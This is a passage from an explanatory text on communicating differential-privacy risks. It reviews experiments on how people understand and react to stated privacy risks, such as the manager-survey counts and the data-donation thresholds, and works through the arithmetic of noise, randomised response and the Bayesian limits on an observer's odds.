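On average, people who had seen the number gave answers no closer to it than people who had not. Only the more numerate participants who used the sliders without icons gave significantly better answers. Icon arrays alone did not help. One of the more numerate groups that saw them gave an average answer of around 80%, and Franzen and colleagues suspect these people reversed the 20%. The arrays may also have distracted people, since those who saw only icon arrays were the least likely to remember whether they had donated.

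Donation rates did not differ significantly, so the study gives no clear sign that stating the risk frightens donors away. The evidence is limited, because nobody donated real data and the stated increase was only two percentage points.

Franzen and colleagues reasoned that if people make an informed decision, meaning one that takes the risk into account, those who worry more about privacy should donate less often. Their main finding is that worry made a significant difference in only one of the five groups, the one shown a design that combined sliders and icon arrays. In that group, the estimated chance of donating fell from 99% among the least worried participants to 36% among the most worried.

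The result may not be reliable. In the preliminary study, one of the text explanations containing the 53% figure had produced a similar link between worry and refusal (p = 0.007), but the text with percentages in the main study produced none (p = 0.76). Such a link could also appear without people understanding the risk, because a striking display could remind worried people that they are worried. The group that saw both sliders and icon arrays put the risk at 48% on average, so most of them were probably not weighing a risk of 22%.

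## The survey about a manager: two counts out of 100

The CityCar screens of 2024 showed two risks side by side, one for donating data and one for refusing. In *What Are the Chances?* (2023), Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues had already tested a notice that stated the risk of each choice as a count out of 100. They tested it at several values of ε.

### One critical answer in a team of five

Participants imagined working in a team of five people under one manager. The company surveys the team with a single question, "Do you feel adequately supported by your manager?" The participant has had bad experiences and wants to answer "no". But a manager who suspects this may retaliate by giving the employee a bad review, assigning extra work or trying to get them fired.

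The manager already knows from lunchtime conversations that the other four will answer "yes", but doesn't know how the participant will answer. The manager will receive the number of "no" answers, without names. An exact total would reveal the participant's answer, because a single "no" could only be theirs. The company therefore adds Laplace noise to the total before reporting it, so this is an example of the central model.

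At ε = 0.5, the notice gave these two risks:

- If the employee doesn't take part, 39 out of 100 possible reports will make the manager think the answer was "no".
- If the employee takes part, 61 out of 100 will.

Participants first read that the company would generate many possible reports and send the manager one of them at random. A real company would draw the noise only once, but describing many possible reports provides a clear reference class, which the CityCar notices lacked. The description also confused at least one participant, who thought the company "would send out various reports".

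### Where the two counts come from

The true number of "no" answers is 1 if the employee answers "no", and 0 if she stays out. The noise makes the reported number r higher or lower. Its probability density is

(ε/2)·e^(−ε|r − 1|) if she answered "no"

(ε/2)·e^(−ε|r|) if she did not

Nanayakkara and colleagues assume that the manager thought both cases equally likely before seeing the report. The manager then picks the case that makes the reported number, r, more likely, which is the one whose true total is closer to r. So the manager guesses "no" whenever r is above one half.

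If the employee stays out, the manager makes this guess only when the noise is larger than one half. Half of all Laplace noise is positive, and a share e^(−ε/2) of the positive noise exceeds one half. Out of 100 possible reports, the number that lead to a guess of "no" is therefore

x = 50·e^(−ε/2)

If she takes part, the true total is 1, and the manager misses her "no" only when the noise is below minus one half. This is as likely as noise above one half, so y = 100 − x. At ε = 0.5, e^(−ε/2) is about 0.78, so x is about 39 and y is about 61.

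| ε | Guesses of "no" if she stays out (x) | Guesses of "no" if she takes part (y) | Most correct guesses possible with any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 | 62 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 | 88 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 | 98 |

Whether or not she takes part, the manager guesses correctly y times out of 100. The last column is the worst-case risk from the school drug survey, 100/(1 + e^−ε). The manager can't guess correctly more often than this, whatever kind of noise the company uses.

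At ε = 2, the manager is right 82 times out of 100, below the limit of 88, because some reports fall between 0 and 1. A report above 1 or below 0 is e^ε times as likely in one case as in the other, the most that differential privacy allows, and guesses based on these reports are right 88 times out of 100. But 43% of reports fall between 0 and 1, where the evidence is weaker, and a report of exactly one half is equally likely in both cases. Guesses based on reports in this range are right only about 73 times out of 100, which lowers the average to 82. At ε = 0.1, fewer than 5% of reports fall in this range, so the manager is right almost as often as the limit allows.

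The company could close the gap without changing ε by adding only whole numbers as noise, with each step away from zero making a number e^ε times less likely. No report could then fall between 0 and 1, and the counts at ε = 2 would be 12 and 88 instead of 18 and 82. So two companies with the same ε could truthfully print different counts.

Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that the method works for other kinds of noise if the writer uses the right distribution. It is harder to apply to averages because one person's answer can change an average by much less than the amount the noise has to hide, as in the school drug survey.

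### Guesses and beliefs

In the notice, a manager "believes" that the employee answered "no" as soon as this seems more likely than not. At ε = 0.1, even the most incriminating report leaves the manager only 52.5% sure. A participant who reads that 52 reports will make the manager "believe" something may think the manager would be much more confident than that.

Kazan and colleagues use the same workplace example, also at ε = 0.1, and give almost the same numbers, but with a different meaning. Their 48% and 52% are the lowest and highest probabilities the manager can assign to a "no" after reading the report. At ε = 2, these limits would be 12% and 88%, while the counts of guesses are 18 and 82 out of 100.

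They also suggest telling employees that the manager's probability is unlikely to change by more than 2%. The exact limit is 2.5 percentage points, so rounding down can make the statement false. With Laplace noise and a manager who starts at 50%, about 95 out of 100 reports would change the probability by the full 2.5 points.

The difference between guesses and beliefs matters most when the manager doesn't start at 50%. In an appendix, Nanayakkara and colleagues show that a different prior, P, moves the point at which the manager switches to guessing "no":

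threshold = 1/2 + ln((1 − P)/P)/(2ε)

This formula holds only if the noise allows a report strong enough to overcome the prior. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the employee will answer "no", or odds of 1 to 9. At ε = 2, a report can multiply those odds by at most 7.4, so no report can make a "no" seem more likely than not. The notice would have to give 0 out of 100 for both choices. Yet if the employee takes part, half of the possible reports would raise the manager's probability from 10% to 45%, which might be enough for a vindictive manager to act.

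At ε = 4, the report can change the same manager's mind, and the counts become 2 and 80. With a prior of 90% and ε = 2, both counts would be 100, because the manager would suspect the employee whatever the report showed. The two-count format works well at a prior of 50%, where any evidence decides the guess, but at other priors it can hide large changes in belief.

### Not taking part, or no survey at all

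Franzen and colleagues compared the risk of sharing data with the risk if nobody collected any data. In the manager's case, the risk without any data would be a coin toss, or 50 out of 100. Nanayakkara and colleagues instead compare taking part with not taking part, with the survey going ahead in both cases. They reason that people can rarely stop a data collection but can often decide whether to join it.

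The choice of comparison changes how large the risk looks. At ε = 0.5, the count is 61 if she takes part, 50 if there is no survey, and 39 if she stays out. The increase over staying out is always twice the increase over no survey, because a report without her answer tends to reduce suspicion of her. Comparing with no survey would therefore understate what she can gain by staying out.

The comparison with not taking part also separates what people reveal about themselves from what a study reveals about everyone. *Communicating Differential Privacy* (2025), a Harvard University lecture for data science students, includes an example by Wood and others. Gertrude pays $1,000 a year for life insurance because her insurer puts her chance of dying within the year at 1%. A medical study then finds that coffee drinkers have more strokes. The insurer knows that Gertrude drinks coffee, so it raises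 its estimate to 2% and doubles her premium to $2,000, even if she did not take part in the study.

If she takes part and the study uses ε = 0.01, the insurer's estimate can rise by a further factor of at most e^(2ε), to about 2.04%. Her premium is then at most $2,040. She could be $1,040 worse off than if the study had never been run, but refusing to join would save her at most $40 of that.

The $40 is the relevant figure for a person deciding whether to take part. A regulator or trade union deciding whether the study should happen at all would also need to know about the other $1,000. By the time of the lecture, nobody had systematically tested this explanation on people, whereas the two counts had been tested in an experiment.

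### The experiment

Nanayakkara and colleagues surveyed 963 American adults, whom they recruited on Prolific, a website for paid research. Just over half had a university degree, and about a fifth had studied or worked in computing. Apart from two control groups, each participant read one of three explanations:

- The two counts in words.
- The two counts in words, with an icon array for each.
- Sample reports, consisting of five randomly drawn totals for each choice.

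Each explanation came in four versions, one for each ε in the table of counts. In one setting, employees could stay out of the survey. In the other, they had to respond and could answer "no" truthfully or "yes" untruthfully. The counts are the same in both settings because a false "yes", like staying out, leaves the number of "no" answers at 0.

One control group read about a company that used no protection, so the manager would know the answer for certain. The other read a verbal notice adapted from Xiong and colleagues, which mentioned random noise but gave no numbers.

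The researchers measured comprehension by asking participants whether two statements were true or false, with "don't know" as a third option. The first was that the manager is more likely to suspect a "no" if the employee really gives that answer. This is true at every ε. The second was that the manager is more than twice as likely to suspect a "no" in that case, which is true at ε = 2 and 4 but false at 0.1 and 0.5.

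This was a better test than the CityCar one because it covered the size of the risk. It also used several values of ε, so the right answer to the second question depended on the numbers in the notice.

### Better answers than with sample reports

Participants who read the counts did much better than those who read sample reports. In the preprint, Nanayakkara and colleagues give the differences in the number of correct answers out of 2:

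| Explanation | Compared with sample reports | Compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two counts in words | 0.57 higher | 0.14 higher (not significant) |
| Two counts with icon arrays | 0.71 higher | 0.28 higher |
| Sample reports | – | 0.43 lower |

The published paper replaces these figures with odds ratios, which lead to the same conclusions. Compared with readers of sample reports, readers of the counts in words had 4.7 times the odds of a higher score, and readers of the counts with icon arrays had 7.6 times the odds.

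The counts had a large advantage over sample reports, but the test favoured the counts. Someone who saw 39 and 61 only had to notice that 61 is larger than 39 but less than twice as large, while someone who saw sample reports had to estimate both risks from ten noisy numbers.

Some of these samples were also misleading. Everyone who read sample reports at the same ε saw the same ten numbers, and these were the ones for ε = 0.1:

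| Choice | Sample totals of "no" answers |
|---|---|
| Does not take part, or answers "yes" | 4.0, −12.2, 2.4, 23.7, −13.5 |
| Takes part and answers "no" | 7.1, 3.4, −14.8, −23.0, 0.0 |

The manager would guess "no" from three of the five totals in the first row, because they are above one half, but from only two in the second row. A participant who reasoned correctly from this table would have concluded that answering "no" makes the manager less suspicious, and would have got the first question wrong. Better samples might have narrowed the gap between the explanations.

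The icon arrays probably helped a little. The group that saw them scored 0.14 higher than the group that read only words, and the margins of error in the preprint suggest that chance would rarely produce a difference this large. Icon arrays alone did not help in the later CityCar study, but that study's arrays combined a starting risk and an increase in one picture, while the arrays in this survey showed one count for each choice.

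Only the group shown icon arrays did significantly better than the group without protection. Nanayakkara and colleagues had expected the version without protection to be the easiest to understand, since the manager's conclusion was certain. But the second question may have confused that group, because without protection the chance of suspicion goes from 0 to 100%, and it is odd to ask whether that is more than twice as likely.

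More numerate participants gave more correct answers, as they do in much of the research on medical risks. Scores also rose slightly with ε, perhaps because 7 and 93 are easier to tell apart than 48 and 52.

The group that read the verbal notice did not answer the comprehension questions, because the right answer to the second depends on ε, which the notice left out. The experiment therefore can't show that counts improve comprehension compared with a verbal notice. Cummings and colleagues obscure this when they call the counts "more effective" than existing explanations that omit ε. The counts did better than the verbal notice only on other measures.

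### Feeling informed

One of those measures was whether people felt they had enough information to decide. The odds of a higher rating were 1.8 times as high among participants who read the counts in words as among those who read the verbal notice, and adding icon arrays gave a similar result. Sample reports did no better than the verbal notice. Several people who saw them asked for the kind of information the counts provide, such as the chance that the manager would receive a higher number.

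The counts in words did not clearly improve how well people felt they understood the protection. The odds of a higher rating were 1.6 times as high as with the verbal notice, but the margin of error ran from 0.96 to 2.7, so the true effect could be a worthwhile improvement or none.

Even this result is more favorable to numerical explanations than that of the 2022 CityCar experiment, in which people felt most sure of their understanding after the verbal notice. The difference may be because the verbal notice in the manager survey was less reassuring. It stated only that the manager would be less likely to infer the answer.

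Confidence was again a poor guide to understanding. Men and people with better internet skills were more confident that they understood the protection, but they did not score significantly higher on the two questions.

### Sharing falls as epsilon rises

The participants also said whether they would take part in the company's survey or, where it was mandatory, answer truthfully. They were less willing when the protection was weaker. Each increase of 1 in ε multiplied the odds of sharing by 0.81. At that rate, raising ε from 0.1 to 4 would cut the odds by more than half. For example, if 80% of people shared at ε = 0.1, about 64% would share at ε = 4.

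An organisation would hope to see this result if its notice conveyed the strength of the protection. Some participants clearly used the counts. One decided to give an opinion because the risk was "only slightly higher if I participate than if I don't". But 0.81 pools all three explanations, so it doesn't show how strongly people respond to the counts in particular. People could also respond this way without understanding much, since they may simply find 93 more alarming than 52.

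People were more willing to share after any of the three explanations than after the verbal notice. The odds were 2.5 times as high with the counts in words, 1.9 times with icon arrays and 3.7 times with sample reports. A company that judged its notices only by how many people agreed would therefore choose the sample reports, which people understood worst.

Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest that the difference may be related to how able people felt to decide. The samples may also have made the protection look stronger than it was. For a team of five, totals such as −23.0 and 23.7 look like nonsense, and a reader might conclude that the manager could learn nothing from them. That conclusion is nearly right at ε = 0.1, but people who saw sample reports at larger values of ε also had to judge the protection from a few odd-looking numbers.

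Participants considered more than their privacy. Some refused to lie whatever the consequences, and others wanted their complaint to improve conditions for their colleagues. Nanayakkara and colleagues propose also telling people the chance that their answer will have an effect, such as triggering extra training for the manager. In their scenario, this chance can be the same as the chance that the answer exposes the employee. If any total above one half led to training, then at ε = 0.5 the employee's "no" would lead to training in 61 out of 100 possible reports, and those same reports would expose her.

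The decisions were hypothetical, as in the CityCar studies, so no participant risked a job. More than three quarters said they were concerned or very concerned about retaliation, so they seem to have taken the story seriously.

### No percentages to compare

None of the groups read "39%" and "61%", so the experiment can't show that counts work better than percentages. Comparing the risks of the two choices may have helped people more than the format of the numbers did.

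In their conference slides, Nanayakkara and colleagues justify using counts by citing, among other work, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 experiments and the 2022 CityCar notices. Neither supports using counts in this survey. The 1995 experiments tested natural frequencies, which include the starting probability, but the survey's two counts leave out the manager's starting probability of 50%. The CityCar experiment found no clear advantage for counts over percentages.

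## Medical records and chat messages: the risks people accept

In the survey about a manager, people became less willing to share as ε rose, but the survey did not measure the point at which most people refuse. Weiss and colleagues looked for that point among people asked to donate their own text to train language software.

### 225 decisions in ten minutes

In November 2022, Weiss and colleagues recruited 311 adults on Prolific, 87% of them living in the United Kingdom. Of these, 147 imagined their family doctor asking to share their medical record with a non-profit organisation for research into better treatments. The other 164 imagined a non-profit organisation asking for their instant messages from the last 30 days to build a free language-learning app.

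Participants then saw one risk after another and pressed an arrow key to share or not to share. Each risk was worded "In 1 out of ω cases data misuse can occur", with a number in place of ω. The researchers calculated each number from one of nine values of ε, between 0.01 and 10, and one of five dataset sizes, between 1,000 and 10 million people. They showed each of the 45 combinations five times in random order, for 225 decisions per person. To avoid confusion, they did not mention differential privacy.

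The calculation uses the rescaled privacy leak from the school drug survey, with n as the number of people in the dataset. For that leak, the number in the sentence is

ω = 1 + n/(e^ε − 1)

For example, with 10,000 people and ε = 1, the risk is about 1 in 5,800. Across all 45 combinations, it ranges from 1 in 995 million to 1 in 1.05. This wording doesn't work well for the largest risks, because 96 out of 100 rounds to "1 out of 1".

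Half the participants finished the whole study, including a questionnaire, in less than ten minutes, so they spent under three seconds on each decision. At that speed, many probably chose a threshold and refused whenever ω was below it.

### The 50% thresholds

As ε rose, more of the answers were refusals. Weiss and colleagues drew a logistic curve through these shares, an S-shaped curve that climbs from near 0% to near 100%. They took the value of ε at which the curve crosses 50% as the threshold. Below it, most answers were "share". Across all the data, the threshold was 1.12, and the curve fitted the average answers closely (r² = 0.95). These are the thresholds for each request and dataset size:

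| People in the dataset | Both requests | Medical records | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 100,000 | 1.29 | 2.18 | 0.38 |
| 1 million | 2.81 | 4.02 | 1.58 |
| 10 million | 4.54 | 5.93 | 3.01 |
| All sizes | 1.12 | 2.09 | 0.17 |

An organisation that set ε exactly at a threshold should expect about half of the answers to be refusals, so calling that level "acceptable" overstates how widely people accept it.

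People were much stricter about their messages than about their medical records. Weiss and colleagues conclude that participants considered the messages more sensitive, contrary to earlier research. But the request for medical records came through the participant's own doctor and served medical research, while the request for messages came from an unknown organisation that wanted to build a language-learning app. Participants may have trusted the doctor more or cared less about the app. Messages also contain other people's words, which some participants may not have felt free to share.

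Participants who reported more worry about online privacy on the questionnaire had lower thresholds, but the link was weak (r = −0.16) and explained less than 3% of the variation in thresholds. Skill in using the web made no significant difference.

### The counts behind the thresholds

Participants agreed to a count, not to a threshold such as 4.54, because they never saw ε. Weiss and colleagues do not give the counts at their thresholds, but putting each threshold back into the formula for ω recovers them. The last column gives the worst-case risk at the same ε, compared with 50 out of 100 for blind guessing.

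| People in the dataset | Threshold ε | Risk of "misuse" at the threshold | Worst-case correct guesses out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 1 in 27,500 | 58 |
| 100,000 | 1.29 | 1 in 38,000 | 78 |
| 1 million | 2.81 | 1 in 64,000 | 94 |
| 10 million | 4.54 | 1 in 108,000 | 99 |

The threshold rises almost fifteenfold from the top row to the bottom, while the count people accepted changes by a factor of only four and becomes stricter. People seem to have accepted a roughly similar count throughout, and the formula converted it into a larger ε for each larger dataset.

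The remaining drift in the counts may come from the method, because the nine values of ε were so far apart that the risks on either side of a threshold could differ widely. For example, with 10 million people, participants saw risks of 1 in 187,000 (ε = 4) and 1 in 68,000 (ε = 5), but none in between.

The same conversion, applied to each request separately, gives a risk of about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 27,000 for medical records. For messages, it gives about 1 in 216,000 to 1 in 518,000, excluding the two dataset sizes with a threshold of zero. At the same dataset size, people wanted the risk for their messages to be 14 to 19 times smaller than for their medical records.

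The zeros probably come from the way the curve was fitted. Weiss and colleagues take them to mean that most people would not share at any ε, but when the dataset had 1,000 people and ε was 0.01, participants saw a risk of 1 in 99,500. If most of them accepted 1 in 27,500 when the dataset had 10,000 people, they should have accepted this much smaller risk too. With 1,000 people, nearly all the change from sharing to refusing should happen between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, a tiny part of a scale that runs to 10. A logistic curve fitted over the whole scale can easily miss this change and cross 50% at or below zero.

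The overall threshold of 1.12 has a different problem, because it averages over very different risks. At ε = 1.12, participants saw a risk of 1 in 485 if the dataset had 1,000 people and 1 in 4.8 million if it had 10 million. Weiss and colleagues conclude that no single value of ε suits every case, but others are likely to quote 1.12 on its own.

### Why the dataset size should not matter so much

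The risk in the formula shrinks as the dataset grows because the attacker has to pick one person out of n, as Eve did in the school drug survey. With 10 million candidates, picking the right one is hard even under a weak guarantee.

Most people who worry about their medical record have a different attacker in mind, such as an employer who wants to know whether a particular employee has been treated for depression. The employer only has to decide between yes and no, however many other people are in the dataset. The mathematical guarantee is the same against both kinds of attacker, because its definition does not depend on the number of people in the dataset.

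The gap is widest at ε = 10. With 10 million people, the formula behind the experiment gives a risk of 1 in 455. In the worst case, an attacker choosing between yes and no could be right 99,995 times in 100,000. An organisation could truthfully print either figure if it explained which attack it meant.

Weiss and colleagues use the thresholds to advise developers. A dataset from 10,000 people would need an ε of about 0.31, which they expect would make the system useless. The values between 3 and 6 that are common in research would need data from 10 million people, which they consider unrealistic. A developer who followed this advice and found 10 million donors could raise ε to 4.54 and give each of them a far weaker guarantee. This is backwards, because a large dataset loses less accuracy under strong protection, since noise that ruins a total from 100 people hardly affects a total from a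 million.

They also write that nobody would share data at an ε above 10. They did not test any value above 10, and their own formula conflicts with this claim for very large datasets. With a billion people and ε = 10, the risk would be 1 in 45,400, which is lower than the 1 in 38,000 at their threshold for 100,000 people.

### "Misuse" in "1 out of ω cases"

The formula calculates how much better an attacker becomes at identifying someone. Weiss and colleagues described this to participants more generally as misuse, but either can happen without the other. A curious statistician might identify a patient and do nothing with the knowledge. In the central model, which the experiment assumes, a dishonest employee could copy and sell the raw records whatever the value of ε. Participants who pictured blackmail or fraud were judging something worse than identification alone, which would make them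 accept less risk.

The word "cases" also leaves the reference class unclear, since it could mean people, attacks or datasets. Someone who took each case to be a person would expect fewer than one victim at the threshold for 10,000 people and about 93 at the threshold for 10 million. Under that reading, participants accepted many more victims in the larger dataset, although each person's risk was lower.

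Weiss and colleagues call their wording a natural frequency and cite research by Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and others in support. That research does not apply to their wording, which states a single risk in the 1-in-X format. Because of the 1-in-X effect, participants might have accepted a somewhat higher ε if they had read "10 out of 275,000" instead of "1 out of 27,500". However, the experiments on this effect used much more common risks, such as 1 in 200.

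The format made risks easier to compare because the first number was always 1, so participants had to look only at the second. This probably made their answers more consistent, but it would not help in a notice that gives a single risk. All 311 participants saw the same format, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have accepted a different level of risk if it had been given as a percentage.

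### People who had already decided

Thresholds matter only if people take the stated protection into account. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022), in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, found that most participants did not. They asked Americans to share a year of browsing history, showing only which of 200 websites they had visited. Participants believed the request was real. Those who agreed saw an upload progress bar and learned only at the end that the researchers had collected nothing.

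The method was a form of randomised response. Before sending the list, the browser would change some of the 200 answers at random. The researchers described three strengths of protection to different groups, in which each answer had a 49%, 25% or 1% chance of changing. At 25%, each answer has the same ε as in the tax survey, ln 3, and the epsilons for all 200 answers add up to about 220. The total was 9 at 49% and 920 at 1%.

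In the main experiment, 308 people each read one of three explanations. One came from Uber and gave no number. Another, adapted from Apple, gave the value of ε but not its meaning. The researchers wrote the third, which used a count. In the strongest version, people read that about 98 of their 200 answers would have changed. In the weakest version, the number would be about 2.

Smart and colleagues expected the count to encourage sharing when the protection was strong and discourage it when the protection was nearly worthless, but it did neither to a significant degree. They asked people whether they would share both before and after describing the protection, and 76% gave the same answer both times. Only 36% had been unwilling at the start. Many of those who agreed wrote that they had nothing to hide, trusted the researchers or wanted to help, and these reasons did not depend on ε.

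Among the people who changed their minds, more switched from yes to no than from no to yes. The explanation may not have caused this, because the earlier question was hypothetical and the later one came with notice of an automatic upload. One participant who backed out called the upload "a little daunting".

One result suggested that the count worked for people who cared about privacy. Nine participants who had refused at the start read that the protection would change only 1% of their answers, and all nine refused again. The researchers ran a larger study to check this pattern and found no support for it.

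Poor understanding may also have weakened the effect. In a preliminary experiment with 365 people, Smart and colleagues compared descriptions of the method with descriptions of its outcome, such as the 98 changed answers. The outcome descriptions led to 33% correct answers and the method descriptions to 28%, which is not a significant difference. Across the two experiments, most people knew that a thief who stole the data could not be certain which websites they had visited. Only 29% in one experiment and 39% in the other knew that the same was true of the researchers. People who think the researchers will see which websites they visited have little reason to care how many answers change.

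The manager survey produced a different result, perhaps because its participants faced a specific adversary and could lose their jobs, while many of Smart's participants saw no danger in revealing which websites they visit. The 225 trials of Weiss and colleagues are less comparable with either study, because only one number on the screen changed from one decision to the next, and people naturally respond to a change like that.

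### Watching the noise being added

People notice how strong the protection is when they can see it working. Bullek, Garboski and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Differential Privacy*, 2017) had 228 Americans use their wheel of fortune to answer questions about drug use, sex and infidelity. They presented the questions as a test of an imaginary Facebook feature that would publish the answers on people's profiles. When the wheel called for a fixed answer, "yes" and "no" were equally likely.

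Each participant used three wheels, which required a true answer 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. The other answers were forced, and half of those happen to be true, so on average 70, 80 or 90 out of 100 published answers would be true. The corresponding values of ε are about 0.8, 1.4 and 2.2.

Participants felt more comfortable with the noisier wheels and trusted them more to hide their real answers. The difference between the 40% and 60% wheels was tiny, though, and even with the most protective wheel, people were uneasy about publishing such answers. For a final, very sensitive question, participants could choose their wheel, and more than three quarters chose the 40% one. The 80% wheel, which rarely required a false answer, was over twice as popular as the 60% one.

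Randomised response can force people to lie, and the noise can also make them fear that an innocent answer will look like an admission. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments showing this second problem. In several of them, randomised response produced lower estimates of sensitive behaviour than asking directly, although it is meant to make people more honest.

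People can also see the noise added to text, because it can make sentences unreadable. In *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues (2025) object that Weiss and colleagues showed people a risk but never the protected text. Meisenbacher and colleagues showed 721 people short health-related messages written to a chatbot, with a five-position slider that ran from the original message to a heavily altered one. People kept the original in 59% of 7,210 choices and took the strongest protection in only 2%.

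People kept the original more often when the software replaced single words and produced nonsense than when it rewrote the whole message, even though the instructions said the changes would affect only the stored copy, not the chatbot's reply. Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that people put readable text before privacy. However, the slider started at the original, and some participants may have left it there. None saw a number for the risk, so their choices do not contradict Weiss and colleagues' thresholds. But the choices do suggest that a threshold based on risk alone would miss much of what people react to when they see their own words changed.

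### What people do with real data

People's answers to imaginary requests for data donation can be a poor guide to what they do, although Weiss and colleagues justify using such requests with evidence that answers to imaginary scenarios resemble real behaviour. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data*, asked more than 900 German Facebook users to download their data and hand them over. About 80 out of every 100 were willing, but only about 27 succeeded. Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025), in *Can’t get enough data*, put the usual rate at no more than 25% when researchers ask for a donation at the end of a survey.

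Effort probably explains part of the gap, because downloading a Facebook archive takes much longer than pressing an arrow key. The obstacles also vary between services. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of four platforms in which TikTok users were less likely to complete a donation than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. An organisation can't assume that half of the people it asks will donate at the 50% point on Weiss and colleagues' curve.

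Far more people agree to share their data when sharing is easy and they trust the recipient. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, had 205 Swiss residents question a chatbot about upcoming votes, then asked them to donate the conversations to train a public AI model. Nearly 92% agreed, believing the donation was real. Neither a label explaining how the project handled data nor a panel of privacy settings changed the rate, though with so few refusals it had little room to rise. People who got the panel did use it to restrict what the project could do with their data.

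Much the same seems to hold for medical data. Wang (2026), in *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data*, surveyed 494 Americans and found that describing privacy protections did not significantly raise their willingness to donate. Whether the recipient was a non-profit, how trusting people were in general and whether they had donated before all mattered more. The descriptions covered guarantees such as anonymisation and deletion after a set time, but included no stated risk.

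In an online experiment with 1,696 US citizens, Hillebrand found that how willing people said they were to donate data depended on the stated risk of a leak but not on how much good the data would do. They were also less willing to give data to private companies than to universities or the government.

Studies of real data donation can be too small to settle such questions. Chen and Pino (2026), in *Me Among Us*, invited 24 design students to give their university their calendar data, and 15 did. Seven of the eight students who had seen their own calendars compared with those of others donated, as did three of the eight who had seen only combined data. Even this large difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

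*Privacy Elasticity* (Dekel, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that varied ε itself. Each of 328 people repeatedly divided $10 of real money between themselves and a fund that benefited their group of eight. Afterwards, each person stood before an audience while an experimenter read out a noisy version of what they had given in one randomly chosen round. The amount of noise differed between rounds.

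People gave more when there was less noise, presumably because they wanted to look generous. The effect was small, with contributions rising by about 0.07% when the factor e^ε rose by 1%. If that rate held for larger changes, tripling the factor would raise contributions by about 8%. The result was nearly the same in the opening round, before people knew that the noise would vary, so they were not just reacting to a changing number. Participants were deciding how to behave in front of others, not whether to hand over a medical record, but the noise did affect what their group would hear about them.

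## A health survey worked out in natural frequencies

The privacy experiments gave participants already-calculated risks, sometimes two side by side. None of them divided one population into subgroups, as the bowel-cancer problem does. Doing this for a privacy risk takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### From 20 in 1,000 to 15 in 260

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 workers at a company whether they have a chronic illness that about 20 in 1,000 people have. They use the two coins from the tax survey, so ε is ln 3 and each recorded answer has a 75% chance of being true. A manager then obtains the recorded answers, along with the workers' names.

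- 20 workers have the illness. Of these, about 15 have a "yes" on record and 5 have a "no".
- 980 workers do not have it. Of these, about 245 have a "yes" on record and 735 have a "no".

So 260 workers have a "yes" on record, and 15 of them are ill. The manager should put the chance that any one of them is ill at about 6 in 100, up from 2 in 100 before seeing the record. Of the 740 workers with a "no" on record, 5 are ill, which is less than 1 in 100.

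Readers can also calculate ε from these counts, but not from "6 in 100" alone. Three quarters of the ill workers (15 of 20) have a "yes" on record, compared with one quarter of the others (245 of 980). A "yes" is therefore three times as likely for someone who is ill, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3.

### The limit on the odds

The limit on an observer's odds, which the tax survey illustrated, follows from Bayes' rule. For any output a,

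P(ill | a) / P(not ill | a) = [P(ill) / P(not ill)] × [P(a | ill) / P(a | not ill)]

The first ratio on the right is the observer's prior odds. The second compares how likely the output is in two datasets that differ only in this person's answer. As *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* points out, differential privacy limits exactly this second ratio, to e^ε. Therefore

posterior odds ≤ e^ε × prior odds

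In the health survey, the prior odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. After a recorded "yes" they are 15 to 245, or 3 to 49, which is exactly three times as high. After a recorded "no" they are 5 to 735, or 1 to 147, which is exactly a third of the prior odds. Randomised response therefore reaches the limit in both directions.

For an observer who starts with probability p, the same limit is

posterior ≤ p / (p + (1 − p)·e^−ε)

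A manager might already think a worker has a 50% chance of being ill. Of 1,000 such workers, 500 would be ill, and 375 of them would have a "yes" on record. Of the 500 who were not ill, 125 would also have a "yes" on record. So of the 500 workers with a "yes", 375 would be ill, or 75 in 100, which is the worst-case risk for the same ε.

Kazan and colleagues also prove the reverse, that a method is ε-differentially private if it keeps every observer's belief within these limits, whatever the data and the starting probability. The limits are therefore equivalent to the definition, provided they hold for every starting probability.

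Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Privacy*, a primer for readers without technical training, tabulate the limits for values of ε up to 1. The table below extends them to larger values and gives them as counts out of 1,000, to the nearest whole number:

| ε | Observer starts at 20 | Observer starts at 100 | Observer starts at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 109 | 525 |
| 1 | 53 | 232 | 731 |
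| ln 3 | 58 | 250 | 750 |
| 2 | 131 | 451 | 881 |
| 5 | 752 | 943 | 993 |

Some critics object that differential privacy limits relative changes in risk, when people care about absolute ones. In the version Kazan and colleagues quote, someone may accept a large relative increase in a tiny risk but mind a small increase in a risk that is already high. A notice that gave only the factor of three would be open to this objection. Giving the counts before and after lets readers judge both the relative and the absolute change.

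### Six steps

An organisation could write a notice from these calculations as follows.

1. Name the harm and the observer. "Your manager decides that you are ill" is easier to judge than "a leak" or "misuse".
2. Choose a base rate, and say where it comes from.
3. Calculate how many people in each group would have each answer on record. The share of true answers is e^ε/(1 + e^ε).
4. Choose one denominator, large enough to avoid fractions of people. At ε = 1, starting with 1,000 people would put 14.6 ill people on record as a "yes". Starting with 10,000 gives 146 of the 200 who are ill and 2,636 of the 9,800 who are not.
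5. State both outcomes, so that readers see how many people with a "yes" on record are ill and how many are not.
6. Check the rounding. A limit described as "at most" has to be rounded up, so 57.7 in 1,000 becomes 58.

The third step fits randomised response exactly. If an organisation instead adds noise to a total, the same calculation gives the most that any published result could reveal about one person, and many results will reveal less.

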